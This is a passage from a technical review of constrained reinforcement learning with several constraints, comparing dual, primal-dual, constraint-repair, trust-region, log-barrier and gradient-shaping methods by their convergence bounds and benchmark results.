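A nested search would avoid this mistake by running a full bisection on λ_1 for every trial value of λ_2. At ten tests per multiplier, that takes 100 training runs for two constraints and ten billion for ten.

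### Cutting planes

A better method uses all m slacks together. Because the dual function is convex, its gradient at a point λ defines a plane through λ with the optimal multipliers on a known side. A cutting-plane method generalizes bisection to m dimensions. It keeps a region that must contain the optimum, computes the gradient at a central point of the region, and discards the part on the wrong side of the plane.

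A cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at most 63% of its volume, whatever the dimension. Shrinking the region by a factor of 1,000 in each of m directions reduces its volume by a factor of 1,000^m, which takes at most about 15m cuts. Each cut takes one training run, so ten constraints require around 150 runs instead of ten billion.

The centre of gravity is hard to compute in many dimensions. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Lavrik-Karmazin and colleagues, 2023) instead uses Vaidya's cutting-plane method, whose centre is easier to compute. Combining this method with entropy-regularised policy training recovers a linear rate for several constraints. The number of cuts still grows roughly in proportion to m, and each cut requires matrix computations whose running time grows faster than m², so the method suits problems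 with few constraints. According to Lu and colleagues, its rate applies only when ε is very small.

The gap between log²(1/ε) and 1/ε² thus comes mostly from the choice of dual method. When there are few constraints, a dual method can keep the linear rate, but the number of training runs it needs grows with m.

### Removing the coverage assumption

Both papers assume that every policy visits every state with a frequency of at least d, where d is positive. This holds if an episode can start in any state, but a robot that always starts at its charger may never reach some states under some policies. Even when the assumption holds, d is at most one divided by the number of states. The smoothness constant of Ying and colleagues contains the factor 1/d, which is at least a million in a problem with a million states.

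Lu and colleagues avoid the assumption with a different proof. If the multipliers change, the combined reward of any state-action pair changes by at most the sum of the changes in the multipliers. The expected discounted totals from each state and action then change by at most that sum divided by 1 − γ, and the action probabilities change by at most that sum divided by τ(1 − γ). These bounds hold in every state, however rarely the agent visits it. They lead to a smoothness constant of m/(τ(1 − γ)³).

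The factor m is the product of two factors of √m. One comes from converting the sum of the multiplier changes into a Euclidean distance, and the other from combining the changes in the m slacks into the length of one gradient vector.

### From dual descent to one loop

The algorithm of Lu and colleagues repeats the first three steps below for T rounds and then performs the fourth:

1. Starting from the previous policy, make K natural policy gradient updates on the combined reward, with entropy regularisation.
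2. Compute the slack V_i(π) − b_i of every constraint.
3. Replace each λ_i with (1 − βμ) λ_i − β(V_i(π) − b_i), clipped to an interval that starts at 0.
4. Fix the final multipliers and train a policy for them, starting again from the initial policy.

Here β is the step size. The μ term is a second regulariser, which adds (μ/2)(λ_1² + … + λ_m²) to the dual function. It makes the optimal multipliers unique even if two constraints are identical, and it shrinks errors in the multipliers by a constant factor per round.

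This second regulariser has the same effect as loosening the thresholds under a quadratic penalty with α = 1/μ. At the regularised optimum, a constraint with multiplier λ_i violates its threshold by μλ_i. With τ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01 in the three-action problem, the two violations are 0.0047 and 0.0077. The constraint with the larger multiplier has the larger violation, and μ has to be small to keep both violations within ε.

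If K is large enough to solve the inner problem accurately in every round, the method is called dual descent. It then takes about 1/ε² policy updates in total, up to logarithmic factors. Ying and colleagues obtained the same rate, but Lu and colleagues need neither momentum nor coverage.

With K = 1, each round makes one policy update and one multiplier update, as in an ordinary primal-dual method. The policy therefore lags behind the best one for the current multipliers. Lu and colleagues bound this lag by changing the multipliers slowly, and their first analysis gives a total of about 1/ε⁵ updates.

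They improve this to 1/ε^3.5 by starting from a policy that is already nearly optimal for the initial multipliers. Close to the optimum, a policy update roughly squares the remaining error instead of reducing it by a fixed percentage, so the multipliers can change faster. With K updates per round, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, which is 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3. A second or third policy update per round gives most of the theoretical benefit of the full inner loop. Halving the error takes 32 times as many updates under the first single-loop bound, about 11 times as many under the improved one and 4 times as many with dual descent.

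In an experiment with two actions, the 2020 method of Ding and colleagues oscillated, while the single-loop method settled at zero optimality gap and zero constraint violation. On another small problem, the single-loop method converged faster than five earlier last-iterate methods, after a grid search over each method's settings.

### How the bounds depend on m and the margin

The theorems of Lu and colleagues give only the power of ε, but their proofs contain the constants needed to work out the dependence on m and the joint margin ζ. The table omits logarithms and factors for the horizon and the number of actions. The last column uses the earlier example in which ten constraints shrink the margin from 0.95 to 0.05.

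| Version | Policy updates | Increase from 1 to 10 constraints, same margin | Increase with the smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual descent | m/(ζε²) | 10 times | 190 times |
| Single loop, good initial policy | m²/(ζ²ε^3.5) | 100 times | 36,100 times |
| Single loop, any initial policy | m^3.5/(ζ³ε⁵) | 3,162 times | about 22 million times |

The margin ζ matters because the bound on each multiplier is proportional to 1/ζ. The regulariser leaves a violation of μλ_i, so keeping the violation on the order of ε requires μ to be proportional to ζε, and a smaller μ slows the convergence of the multipliers. The single-loop versions also need smaller multiplier steps when the number of constraints m is large or ζ is small, because otherwise the multipliers change faster than the policy can adapt. With a good initial policy and K updates per round, the bound grows as (m/ζ)^(1 + 2/2^K), so a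 few more updates per round also weaken the dependence on m.

Dual descent depends less strongly on m than the mixture guarantee of Buckley and colleagues, whose number of rounds grows as m². Both methods solve the policy problem accurately in every round, so requiring a single policy does not by itself worsen the dependence on m. The dependence worsens when the inner loop that solves the policy problem is dropped.

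All three bounds can be very loose. In the three-action problem with τ = 0.1, μ = 0 and a step size of 0.1, one policy update gives the exact softmax policy. Near the optimum, the error in the multipliers then shrinks by at least 12% per round.

### Which earlier results cover several constraints

Lu and colleagues compare their work with nine earlier last-iterate results for finite problems. Besides the papers by Ying and Gladin, the comparison covers five sources. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), by Ding, Wei and colleagues, contains two methods. In *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues regularise only the multipliers. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues regularise both the policy and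 the multipliers. The other two sources are *ReLOAD* (2023), by Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, and an augmented Lagrangian method that Lu and colleagues published earlier in 2026.

| Earlier result | Constraints | Policy updates | Assumes coverage | Other limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying, momentum | Several | 1/ε² | Yes | Inner loop |
| Ying, bisection | One | Logarithmic | Yes | Inner loop |
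| Ding 2023, first method | One | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Restricted set of policies |
| Ding 2023, second method | One | Logarithmic | Yes | Possibly unbounded constants |
| Gladin | Several | Logarithmic | Yes | Inner loop, very small ε only |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Several | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Inner loop |
| Montenegro | Several | 1/ε² | Yes | Possibly unbounded constants |
| Moskovitz | Several | No stated rate | No | None listed |
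| Müller | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | No | Fixed-length episodes only |

Two of the three logarithmic rates apply only to problems with one constraint, so a designer who chooses the fastest guarantee in this literature will probably get one that does not cover several constraints. Among the earlier results for several constraints, only those of Moskovitz and Müller avoid the coverage assumption. At Müller's rate, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many updates.

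The comparison lists four more results for policies that generalise across states, two of which are limited to one constraint. Lu and colleagues extend their 1/ε^3.5 rate to policies built from a fixed set of features, with several constraints. The features have to represent the agent's value estimates to within an error of order ε⁴, or about one part in ten thousand for ε = 0.1. This seems demanding for a large control problem, and they leave tests on such problems to future work. Their analysis for finite problems also assumes exact values, which in practice the agent has to estimate from samples.

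### Updating the multipliers during use

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the multipliers as part of the state and keep updating them while the agent is in use, rather than searching for one final set. They do this because no fixed weights produce the required behaviour in their patrolling problem, but switching between weights does.

During training, the policy receives a multiplier vector λ along with the state and learns to maximise the combined reward for many different values of λ. During use, time is divided into epochs of T_0 steps. After each epoch, the agent updates every multiplier:

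λ_i ← [λ_i − (η/T_0) × the sum over the epoch of (u_i(s_t, a_t) − b_i)]_+

Each multiplier measures the accumulated shortfall in its utility. When the shortfall is large enough, the policy switches to behaviour that reduces it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average of every utility then meets its threshold with probability one. This is stronger than a mixture guarantee because it holds within each run. Their proof assumes joint strict feasibility. The expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible value of |u_i − b_i|.

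With several constraints, this reward bound should contain a factor of m. If we list one constraint m times, all the copies have the same multiplier, and their sum changes m times as fast. This is equivalent to a single constraint with step size mη, so the bound becomes mηB²/2. To keep the same reward guarantee, the step size must therefore be proportional to 1/m. The printed bound is correct if B instead limits the Euclidean length of the vector of all m deviations.

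Smaller steps also make the agent slower to correct a deficit. If the multipliers start at zero, the average shortfall of utility i after t steps is at most T_0 λ_i/(ηt). For the same multiplier, a step size ten times smaller makes this bound ten times larger.

In the patrolling problem, the agent's policy in the first monitored region switched between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy solves the task alone, but the agent spent a third of its time there over the whole run by alternating between them. A policy trained for all multipliers can switch immediately, whereas an ordinary primal-dual method switched much more slowly because it had to relearn the appropriate behaviour. Its multiplier passed the critical value of 1 at about iteration 382,000, but its policy changed only at about iteration 390,000, and the violation kept growing in between.

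Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested four constraints, which required an agent moving in a square to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. However, the requirements add up to only half the agent's time. The task also had no separate reward, so the experiment does not measure how much reward the method loses.

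State augmentation requires the agent to measure every utility during deployment, and it allows long periods of violation if the agent makes up for them later. This is acceptable for a patrol that must visit each region often enough, but much less suitable for a limit on collisions, because driving carefully later does not undo a crash. The policy also has to perform well across an m-dimensional range of multipliers, and the experiments do not show how much more training this takes as m grows.

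## Methods that use no learned multipliers

A primal-dual method reacts to a violation with a delay, because a multiplier has to grow before it changes the policy. Other methods act directly on the current constraint values. Constraint-rectified policy optimisation repairs one violated constraint at a time, trust-region methods solve a small constrained problem at every update, and log barriers keep the policy away from the edge of the feasible set throughout training. Adding constraints hardly affects the guarantee for constraint repair but exponentially weakens the one for log barriers.

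### Repairing one constraint at a time

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, propose an algorithm that does the following in each iteration:

1. Estimate the reward value and all m utility values of the current policy.
2. If every utility is at least b_i − κ, where κ is a small tolerance, store the policy and take a natural policy gradient step that increases the reward.
3. Otherwise, pick any constraint that falls short by more than κ and take a step that increases its utility, ignoring the reward and the other constraints.

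At the end, the algorithm returns one of the stored policies at random.

For a finite problem with n state-action pairs, the optimality gap and every constraint violation are on average at most of order √n/((1 − γ)^1.5 √T) after T iterations. The bound does not contain m, so ten constraints need no more iterations than one. (The corresponding bound of Ding and colleagues does not contain n, so constraint repair has the weaker guarantee in large problems.)

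The dependence on m drops out because every repair reduces the same quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π⋆ to the current policy. This divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the states that π⋆ visits. A step of size α on any value function reduces it by at least α times the amount by which π⋆'s value exceeds the current policy's, minus an error of order α². Since π⋆ meets every threshold, its value exceeds the current policy's by more than κ on any utility that falls short of its threshold by more than κ. Each repair therefore reduces the divergence by about the same minimum amount, whichever constraint it addresses. The divergence cannot fall below zero, which limits the total number of repairs across all constraints.

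Repairing one constraint can temporarily break another. Suppose the policy in the three-action problem plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.43, 0.29 and 0.28, and the tolerance is 0.015. Only utility 2 falls short by more than the tolerance. A repair with α = 0.1 multiplies the probability of C by e^0.1 and rescales, which changes the probabilities to 0.418, 0.282 and 0.301. Now utility 1 is too low. Repairing it gives 0.406, 0.302 and 0.292, and both utilities are within tolerance. The divergence falls from 0.0019 to 0.0010 and then to 0.0002, so the first repair made progress even though it broke constraint 1.

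The argument assumes only that a feasible policy exists, even if it has no slack. Constraint repair therefore works even when both thresholds are 0.5, where the joint margin is zero and the optimal multipliers are unbounded. No policy can meet thresholds of 0.6, so an algorithm with a tolerance below 0.1 never stores a policy and has none to return, which makes the conflict between the constraints obvious.

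The number of constraints still matters a little, because the algorithm has to estimate m + 1 values accurately in every iteration. The published proof controls only the error of the value that each step improves, although its bound on the violations also depends on the utility estimates made during reward steps. Covering all m + 1 estimates multiplies the work of evaluating a policy by about log(m + 1).

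Constraint repair also makes it easier to get one usable policy. Every stored policy meets each threshold to within κ plus the estimation error, so an engineer can keep the one with the highest estimated reward, which must be at least as good as the average, instead of drawing one at random. An engineer cannot choose this way among the policies that a primal-dual method averages. During training, however, the agent still runs policies that violate constraints, and the theorem does not limit by how much.

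Xu and colleagues tested constraint repair on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, with two constraints each. The method kept both constraint values close to their limits. A primal-dual method also ended with feasible policies, but it enforced the constraints too strongly or too weakly during training and earned less reward. The best multiplier step size for the primal-dual method was 0.005 in one task and 0.0005 in the other, while constraint repair had almost the same learning curves on the arm task with tolerances between 0.5 and 10.

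### Solving a small problem at every update

A trust-region method limits how far one update can move the policy, so that local estimates of its value stay reliable. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the constraints to this local problem. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, g the gradient of the reward value, a_i the gradient of utility i and c_i its current slack. Let H be the matrix for which ½ xᵀHx approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. To a first approximation, each update solves

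maximise g·x subject to c_i + a_i·x ≥ 0 for every i, and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

When the trust region limits the step, the solution has the form

x = (1/ν_0) H⁻¹ (g + ν_1 a_1 + … + ν_m a_m)

with one dual variable ν_0 for the trust region and one for each constraint. The ν_i are multipliers too, but the algorithm computes them afresh at every update, so they cannot lag behind the policy.

With one constraint, the update has an explicit formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) distinguishes three cases for a similar problem: the best step for the reward already satisfies the constraint, the constraint binds inside the trust region, or no step in the region satisfies it. *CSPO* (2026), which reviews the method for a single cost, also gives a separate rule for the infeasible case.

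With m constraints, any of the 2^m subsets may bind, which is 1,024 subsets for ten constraints. Once we know which constraints bind, a small system of linear equations still gives the step, but no single formula identifies them, so a numerical solver has to find them. This takes little computation because the dual problem is convex and has only m + 1 variables. For a large neural network, computing H⁻¹a_i for every constraint probably takes longer than solving the dual.

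Achiam and colleagues also bound the damage from a single update. If the exact local problem is feasible, the new policy violates constraint i by at most

√(2δ) γ ε_i/(1 − γ)²

where ε_i is the largest change in expected utility, in any state, from taking one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. Each constraint has its own bound, so m does not appear. The bound is loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it is 1,400 ε_i, while a utility between 0 and 1 per step can total at most 100.

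### When no single update is enough

If the current policy is feasible, the local problem has a solution, since leaving the policy unchanged (x = 0) satisfies every constraint. After a violation, or from a bad starting policy, the problem may have no solution. With one constraint, the algorithm can then move in the direction that reduces the violation fastest, but with several, there may be no single direction that does this for all of them.

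Suppose two constraints are each violated by 0.1, and the trust region allows steps up to length 0.2. The constraint gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.9, so a step along one gradient worsens the other constraint almost as much as it improves its own. A step of length 0.1 repairs either constraint alone. The best direction for both lies halfway between the gradients and improves each constraint at a rate of only about 0.224, so repairing both requires a total length of about 0.45, more than one update allows.

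Here, repairing the constraints in turn takes 29 steps to bring both shortfalls below 0.01, while moving in the shared direction removes them completely in three. The first repair widens the other shortfall from 0.1 to 0.19, and each later repair leaves a shortfall 90% as large as the one it removed.

When the local problem is infeasible, the algorithm in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) searches for the shortest step that repairs all the violated constraints and keeps the others satisfied, then shortens it to fit the trust region. It limits the improvement sought in each constraint to what the trust region would allow for that constraint alone, so that constraints with large gradients don't dominate the step.

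They prove that these steps reach a feasible policy in finite time if the trust region is small enough, some policy satisfies all the constraints with slack, and the constraint functions are smooth and convex in the policy's parameters. They consider the assumptions reasonable because related work on multi-task learning uses similar ones. Convexity still seems a strong assumption for a neural network policy, whose value functions are generally not convex in its parameters.

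In simulated locomotion tasks with several constraints, the full algorithm satisfied all of them in about half as many steps as the next best method. It also estimates costs differently, so the speedup may not come entirely from repairing constraints jointly.

### Staying inside the feasible set

Steps towards the boundary of the feasible set can overshoot it. According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), ordinary trust-region methods can oscillate around a constraint and often satisfy constraints less well than methods with a barrier penalty. A log barrier replaces the constrained problem with the unconstrained objective

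B(θ) = V_r(θ) + η × the sum over i of log(V_i(θ) − b_i)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and η is a small positive weight. As any slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a policy that maximises B stays strictly feasible. The gradient of B is the reward gradient plus each utility gradient times η/(V_i(θ) − b_i). This factor acts as a multiplier that the current slack determines.

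In the three-action problem with η = 0.01, the barrier objective is highest when utility 1 has a slack of 0.02 and utility 2 has a slack of 0.0125. The factors are then 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 and 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8, which equal the optimal multipliers. The reward is 0.59, which is 0.02 below the optimum because each constraint lowers it by η = 0.01. With m constraints the loss can reach mη, so η must shrink in proportion to 1/m to keep the loss below ε.

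*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) develops a log-barrier method for systems that must remain safe while an algorithm experiments on them. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves that a log-barrier method finds a nearly optimal policy in constrained reinforcement learning without a simulator. Training has to start from a known policy with slack on every constraint. With several constraints, this is more demanding than the Slater condition, which only requires that such a policy exist.

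The algorithm chooses its step size so that no slack can fall by more than half in one update. Let s_i be a cautious estimate of slack i, β_i an upper estimate of how fast utility i changes along the step, and M a bound on how fast the gradients change. The step may be no longer than

the minimum over i of s_i/(2β_i + √(M s_i))

A second limit keeps the step short enough for the barrier to increase reliably. With M = β_i = 1, a slack of 0.1 allows a step of about 0.043, and a slack of 0.001 allows about 0.0005. One nearly binding constraint can therefore slow the whole update.

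These steps keep every training policy feasible with high probability. If each estimate fails with probability δ, the probability of a violation during T iterations is at most mTδ. This guarantee is stronger than a bound on the average or final violation because it covers every policy in the run. But the number of sample runs needed to estimate the barrier's gradient grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest slack, so halving that slack requires 16 times as many runs.

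### A direction that improves every constraint

To limit this effect, the policy must be able to move away from the boundary. Ni and Kamgarpour assume an extended Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, which requires positive numbers ν and ℓ such that, at every feasible θ, there is a single direction of length 1 in which every constraint with slack at most ν improves at a rate greater than ℓ.

With one constraint, the gradient is the best direction, so the condition only requires the gradient's length to stay above ℓ near the boundary. Ni and Kamgarpour write that a single constraint satisfies the condition trivially. That claim is slightly too strong, because the constraint y³ ≥ 0 has a zero gradient at its boundary.

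With several constraints, a single direction must improve every near-active constraint. If two constraint gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, one direction can improve both constraints at a rate of at most √((1 + c)/2). This limit is 0.71 for perpendicular gradients, about 0.22 for a cosine of −0.9 and zero for opposite gradients. Even when the gradients don't conflict, the limit can fall as the number of constraints, m, grows. For m perpendicular gradients of length 1, it is 1/√m, or 0.32 for ten constraints.

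Usmanova and colleagues prove that a strictly feasible point guarantees the condition in a convex problem. Policy optimization is not generally convex in θ, but the joint margin ζ can still help. The best shared rate equals the length of the shortest weighted average of the near-active gradients, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Each such average is the gradient of one combined utility, and a policy with slack ζ on every constraint has a combined utility at least ζ − ν higher than the current policy's.

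Ni and Kamgarpour separately assume that policies explore enough and that the policy class is rich enough. If these assumptions also cover the strictly feasible policy and the approximation error is negligible, the gradient cannot be tiny while a much better policy exists. The shared rate ℓ is then at least proportional to ζ − ν. However, the exploration assumption fails as softmax policies become deterministic, so the constant of proportionality, and with it the guaranteed rate, can approach zero even when the margin is large.

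### An exponential bound

For an error of order ε, up to logarithms and the effect of a limited policy class, Ni and Kamgarpour's sample bound is proportional to

ε^(−6) ℓ^(−6m) (1 − γ)^(−10 − 12m)

At γ = 0.9, each added constraint multiplies the last factor by 10^12. At a shared rate of 0.224, it also multiplies the middle factor by 8,000. The bound grows exponentially in the number of constraints m, whereas the primal-dual sample bounds grow at most as m³. The printed bound understates this growth because its order notation treats m as fixed and omits a factor that grows roughly as m^(6m).

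The exponent comes from how the proof keeps the policy away from the boundary. Usmanova and colleagues show that the product of the small slacks does not decrease near the boundary. With one constraint, that product is the slack itself, but with two, one slack can shrink while the other grows. For example, suppose m constraints are near-active, none of their slacks exceeds 0.01, and the product of those slacks stays above 0.001^m. The smallest slack is then at least 0.001 for one constraint, 0.0001 for two and 0.00001 for three.

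This is an upper bound, and the number of samples actually needed may be far lower. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that where the barrier's gradient is zero, the smallest slack is at least of order ηℓ/m, which shrinks only as 1/m. The exponential factor comes from keeping the policies before that point safe. If a better proof showed that their slacks were similarly large, the sample bound would no longer be exponential in m. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the large number of samples needed near the boundary is due to their algorithm and its analysis or to the requirement to explore safely.

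In a small grid world, the method and two alternatives all stayed feasible during training, but the alternatives needed manual tuning of their step sizes.

### Without a shared direction

In Appendix B.2, Ni and Kamgarpour construct an example in which the barrier leads the algorithm extremely close to the boundary. It is an ordinary optimisation problem with two variables:

maximise −y subject to y^p + x ≥ 0 and y^p − 2x ≥ 0

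where p is an odd number. The optimum is x = y = 0. For p of at least 3, the two constraint gradients there point in exactly opposite directions along the x-axis. The point x = 0, y = 1 satisfies both constraints with a slack of 1, so strict feasibility alone does not prevent the problem.

The barrier is highest at y = 2pη and x = −y^p/4, where the slacks are 0.75y^p and 1.5y^p. The table lists these slacks for η = 0.01. The values in its last column come from applying the inverse fourth-power rule to the smaller slack.

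| p | Smaller slack | Larger slack | Samples per gradient estimate, relative to p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.00016 | 0.00032 | about 70 million |
| 5 | 0.0000075 | 0.000015 | 16 trillion |

At p = 1, both constraints improve as y increases, and the slacks are comparable to η. For larger p, this shared improvement vanishes near the optimum, so the barrier can keep the solution only a tiny distance from the boundary.

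Ni and Kamgarpour refer to this example when they warn of iterates exponentially close to the boundary, but the slacks in the example shrink only as a power of η, η^p. The exponential figure comes from their worst-case theorem, which does not assume the extended condition. The barrier does not decrease during training, and the reward value is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the smallest slack cannot fall below the order of exp(−1/(η(1 − γ))). With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). The theorem guarantees feasibility even at slacks this small, but the number of sample runs it requires per iteration grows as exp(4/η).

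## When constraint gradients overlap or conflict

The plain Lagrangian method trains a neural network on the reward gradient plus m constraint gradients, each weighted by its multiplier. When training is short and the multipliers lag behind the policy, gradients that point in the same direction add up to an excessive correction, and those that point in opposite directions cancel.

### Comparisons from 2026

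*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with ten others on simulated robots that learn from a fixed dataset. The robots have up to three costs: leaving the permitted area or colliding, moving too fast, and moving too slowly. The comparison reports the largest ratio of any cost to its budget, so a value of at most 1 means the robot stayed within every budget.

Three of the ten methods use learned multipliers. On the two tasks with two costs, these methods met the budgets in three of six results. On the eight tasks with three costs, they met them in none of the 24 results. The safest of the three methods scored 0.98 and 0.97 on the two-cost tasks, but 1.76 and 1.79 on the same tasks with a third cost added.

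CORMA met every budget on all ten tasks, so the budgets were compatible. It trains one model per constraint to predict how much reward is realistic given that constraint's remaining budget. One network combines these predictions into a single reward target, and another chooses actions to reach it. When Ni and colleagues replaced the separate models with a joint one, the robot exceeded at least one budget on every task.

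The paper attributes the failures of the multiplier methods to conflicting gradients. This is plausible, but its experiments do not measure the gradients, and adding a third cost can also make a task harder by shrinking the margin by which a policy can satisfy all the constraints at once.

Adding multipliers does not always worsen results. The Safety Gymnasium benchmark normally sums several kinds of cost into one number. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) separates these costs on a driving task with hazards and fragile vases, giving each its own multiplier and cost-predicting network. At one selected setting of the separate cost limits, the agent achieved a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, compared with a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2 for the version with a single summed cost.

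### Measuring overlap and conflict

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify pairs of constraints by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. With a_i for the gradient of utility i with respect to the policy's parameters,

cos(i, j) = a_i·a_j / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖)

For chosen positive thresholds κ, σ and η, two constraints are

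- κ-redundant if the cosine is at least κ,
- σ-conflicting if it is at most −σ,
- η-independent if it lies between −η and η.

Using costs instead of utilities reverses both gradients, so the cosine between them does not change. Each label describes the constraints at a single policy, so two constraints can be redundant early in training and independent later.

Their example is a car that must keep to its lane, avoid collisions and stay above a minimum speed. In the situation they draw, much the same change in behaviour reduces both the lane and collision costs, so those two constraints are redundant, but lane keeping conflicts with the minimum speed.

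Suppose two constraint gradients have length 1 and equal weights. If their cosine is 0.9, a step along their sum improves each constraint 1.9 times as fast as a step along its own gradient. If the cosine is −0.9, each constraint improves only a tenth as fast. If the cosine is still −0.9 but the weights are 2 and 1, the first constraint improves at a rate of 1.1 while the second gets worse at a rate of 0.8.

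Overlap would do no lasting harm if training ran to convergence. If a constraint appears k times, the copies' multipliers eventually sum to the correct weight. Until then, the copies act like one constraint with a multiplier learning rate k times higher.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, tested that learning rate with a single cost. Raising it shrank the swings in cost, but very high rates also reduced the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and left the agent little time to improve at its task. This matches the over-caution that Yao and colleagues attribute to redundant constraints.

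Conflicting constraints can trap a policy near its starting point. If it moves away in either direction, a large gradient from one of the constraints pushes it back, and the reward gradient is too weak to overcome that push. Yao and colleagues accept that averaging all the constraint gradients should in principle lead to the best policy, but they are concerned about what happens during training.

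### Four choices of weights

Many methods for several constraints share one form. Each update moves the policy in the direction

∇V_r + w_1 λ_1 a_1 + … + w_m λ_m a_m

and the methods differ only in the extra weights w_i:

| Method | Weights |
|---|---|
| All equal | Every w_i is 1 |
| One at random | w_i is 1 for a randomly chosen constraint and 0 for the rest |
| Worst violated | w_i is 1 for the constraint with the largest violation and 0 for the rest |
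| Gradient shaping | w_i is k/m for one constraint drawn at random from a filtered set of k, and 0 for the rest |

Yao and colleagues call the second method CRPO, but it differs from the original constraint-repair algorithm of that name. It uses the reward gradient in every update and may pick a constraint that is already satisfied. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the original algorithm.

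Random choice also weakens the constraints relative to the reward. Each constraint has an average weight of 1/m instead of 1, so its multiplier has to grow m times as large to compensate. Until it does, we should expect high rewards and large violations.

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) applies the worst-violated rule state by state for teams of agents. In states where any constraint fails, the training loss omits the task cost and penalises only the worst violation. This performed better than keeping the task cost in the loss everywhere, though the balance between safety and task cost still depended on the penalty weight.

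### Gradient shaping

At each update, the filter works as follows:

1. Put the constraints in random order, and start the candidate set with the first.
2. Go through the others in turn. Add a constraint if its cosine with every constraint already in the set lies strictly between −σ and κ, and skip it otherwise.
3. Draw one constraint at random from the resulting set of k.
4. Multiply its weighted gradient by k/m and add it to the reward gradient.

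Because the order changes every time, the filter does not drop any constraint permanently.

In the driving example, suppose collision avoidance and minimum speed are close enough to independent. If lane keeping comes first, which happens a third of the time, the filter skips the other two and lane keeping acts alone with weight 1/3. In every other order, the set contains collision avoidance and minimum speed, and one of them acts with weight 2/3.

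In general, a constraint's average weight is its probability of passing the filter divided by m, which gives 1/9 for lane keeping and 2/9 for each of the others. The filter therefore gives the least weight to whichever constraint overlaps or conflicts with the most others, however badly the policy violates it. That constraint's multiplier has to be larger to compensate.

This calculation also makes the comparison with equal weights harder to interpret. Gradient shaping removes overlapping gradients, but it also makes each constraint's average weight at least m times smaller. A baseline with all weights equal to 1/m would separate the two effects, but none of the four methods compared is such a baseline.

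Yao and colleagues bound the constraint gradient that remains after shaping. Let g_t be the shaped gradient at update t, α the learning rate, G an upper limit on the length of each constraint gradient and L a limit on how fast the gradients change. Let N_R and N_C be the average numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints that the filter skips per update. After T updates,

the average of ‖g_t‖² ≤ (V_c(θ_0) − V_c⋆)/(αT) + G² (N_R + N_C) + αG²L/2

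where V_c(θ_0) is the initial constraint cost and V_c⋆ the lowest attainable one. The first term vanishes with longer training, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the third. The middle term does not shrink with either, and it grows with the number of constraints removed. Yao and colleagues see an advantage in this remaining noise, because it may help the policy escape a poor local optimum. The theorem does not prove that it does.

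The bound is also weakest when the filter removes the most constraints. The shaped gradient is a single constraint gradient multiplied by k/m, which is at most 1. If the multipliers are no larger than 1, its squared length cannot exceed G² anyway, so the bound is uninformative once the filter removes an average of one constraint per update. In the driving example, it removes an average of 4/3. One pair of constraints that stays redundant throughout training is enough to make the bound uninformative. Even a small constraint gradient would not show that the policy is feasible.

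(Yao and colleagues assume only that some policy meets all the thresholds, and they write that this keeps the multipliers bounded. That requires a policy with slack on every constraint.)

### The 2023 results

The benchmarks available to Yao and colleagues, Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, had only one cost per task, so Yao's group added the three costs that Ni and colleagues later reused. Yao's group expected the two speed costs to conflict. It expected the area and high-speed costs to be redundant, because a fast robot leaves the area or collides more easily.

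In the main experiments, a ball, a car or a drone earns reward for following a circular path. The table gives results for the ball and the car, averaged over four standard training algorithms with multipliers. In each cell, the first number is the reward and the second is the largest ratio of a cost to its limit. (Some averages printed in the paper do not match its individual results, so these are recalculated from the latter.)

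| Task | Gradient shaping | All equal | One at random | Worst violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two costs | 250, 1.10 | 238, 1.03 | 279, 2.21 | 251, 1.16 |
| Car, two costs | 217, 1.11 | 142, 2.05 | 221, 1.76 | 157, 1.01 |
| Ball, three costs | 293, 0.77 | 164, 1.68 | 696, 2.92 | 99, 1.81 |
| Car, three costs | 197, 0.72 | 22, 2.94 | 213, 1.46 | 5, 2.73 |

The evidence for gradient shaping is strongest with three costs, where shaping met all the limits in six of the eight combinations of robot and training algorithm, while equal weights met them in none. Random choice earned more reward but broke the limits by a wide margin, as the smaller average weight would suggest.

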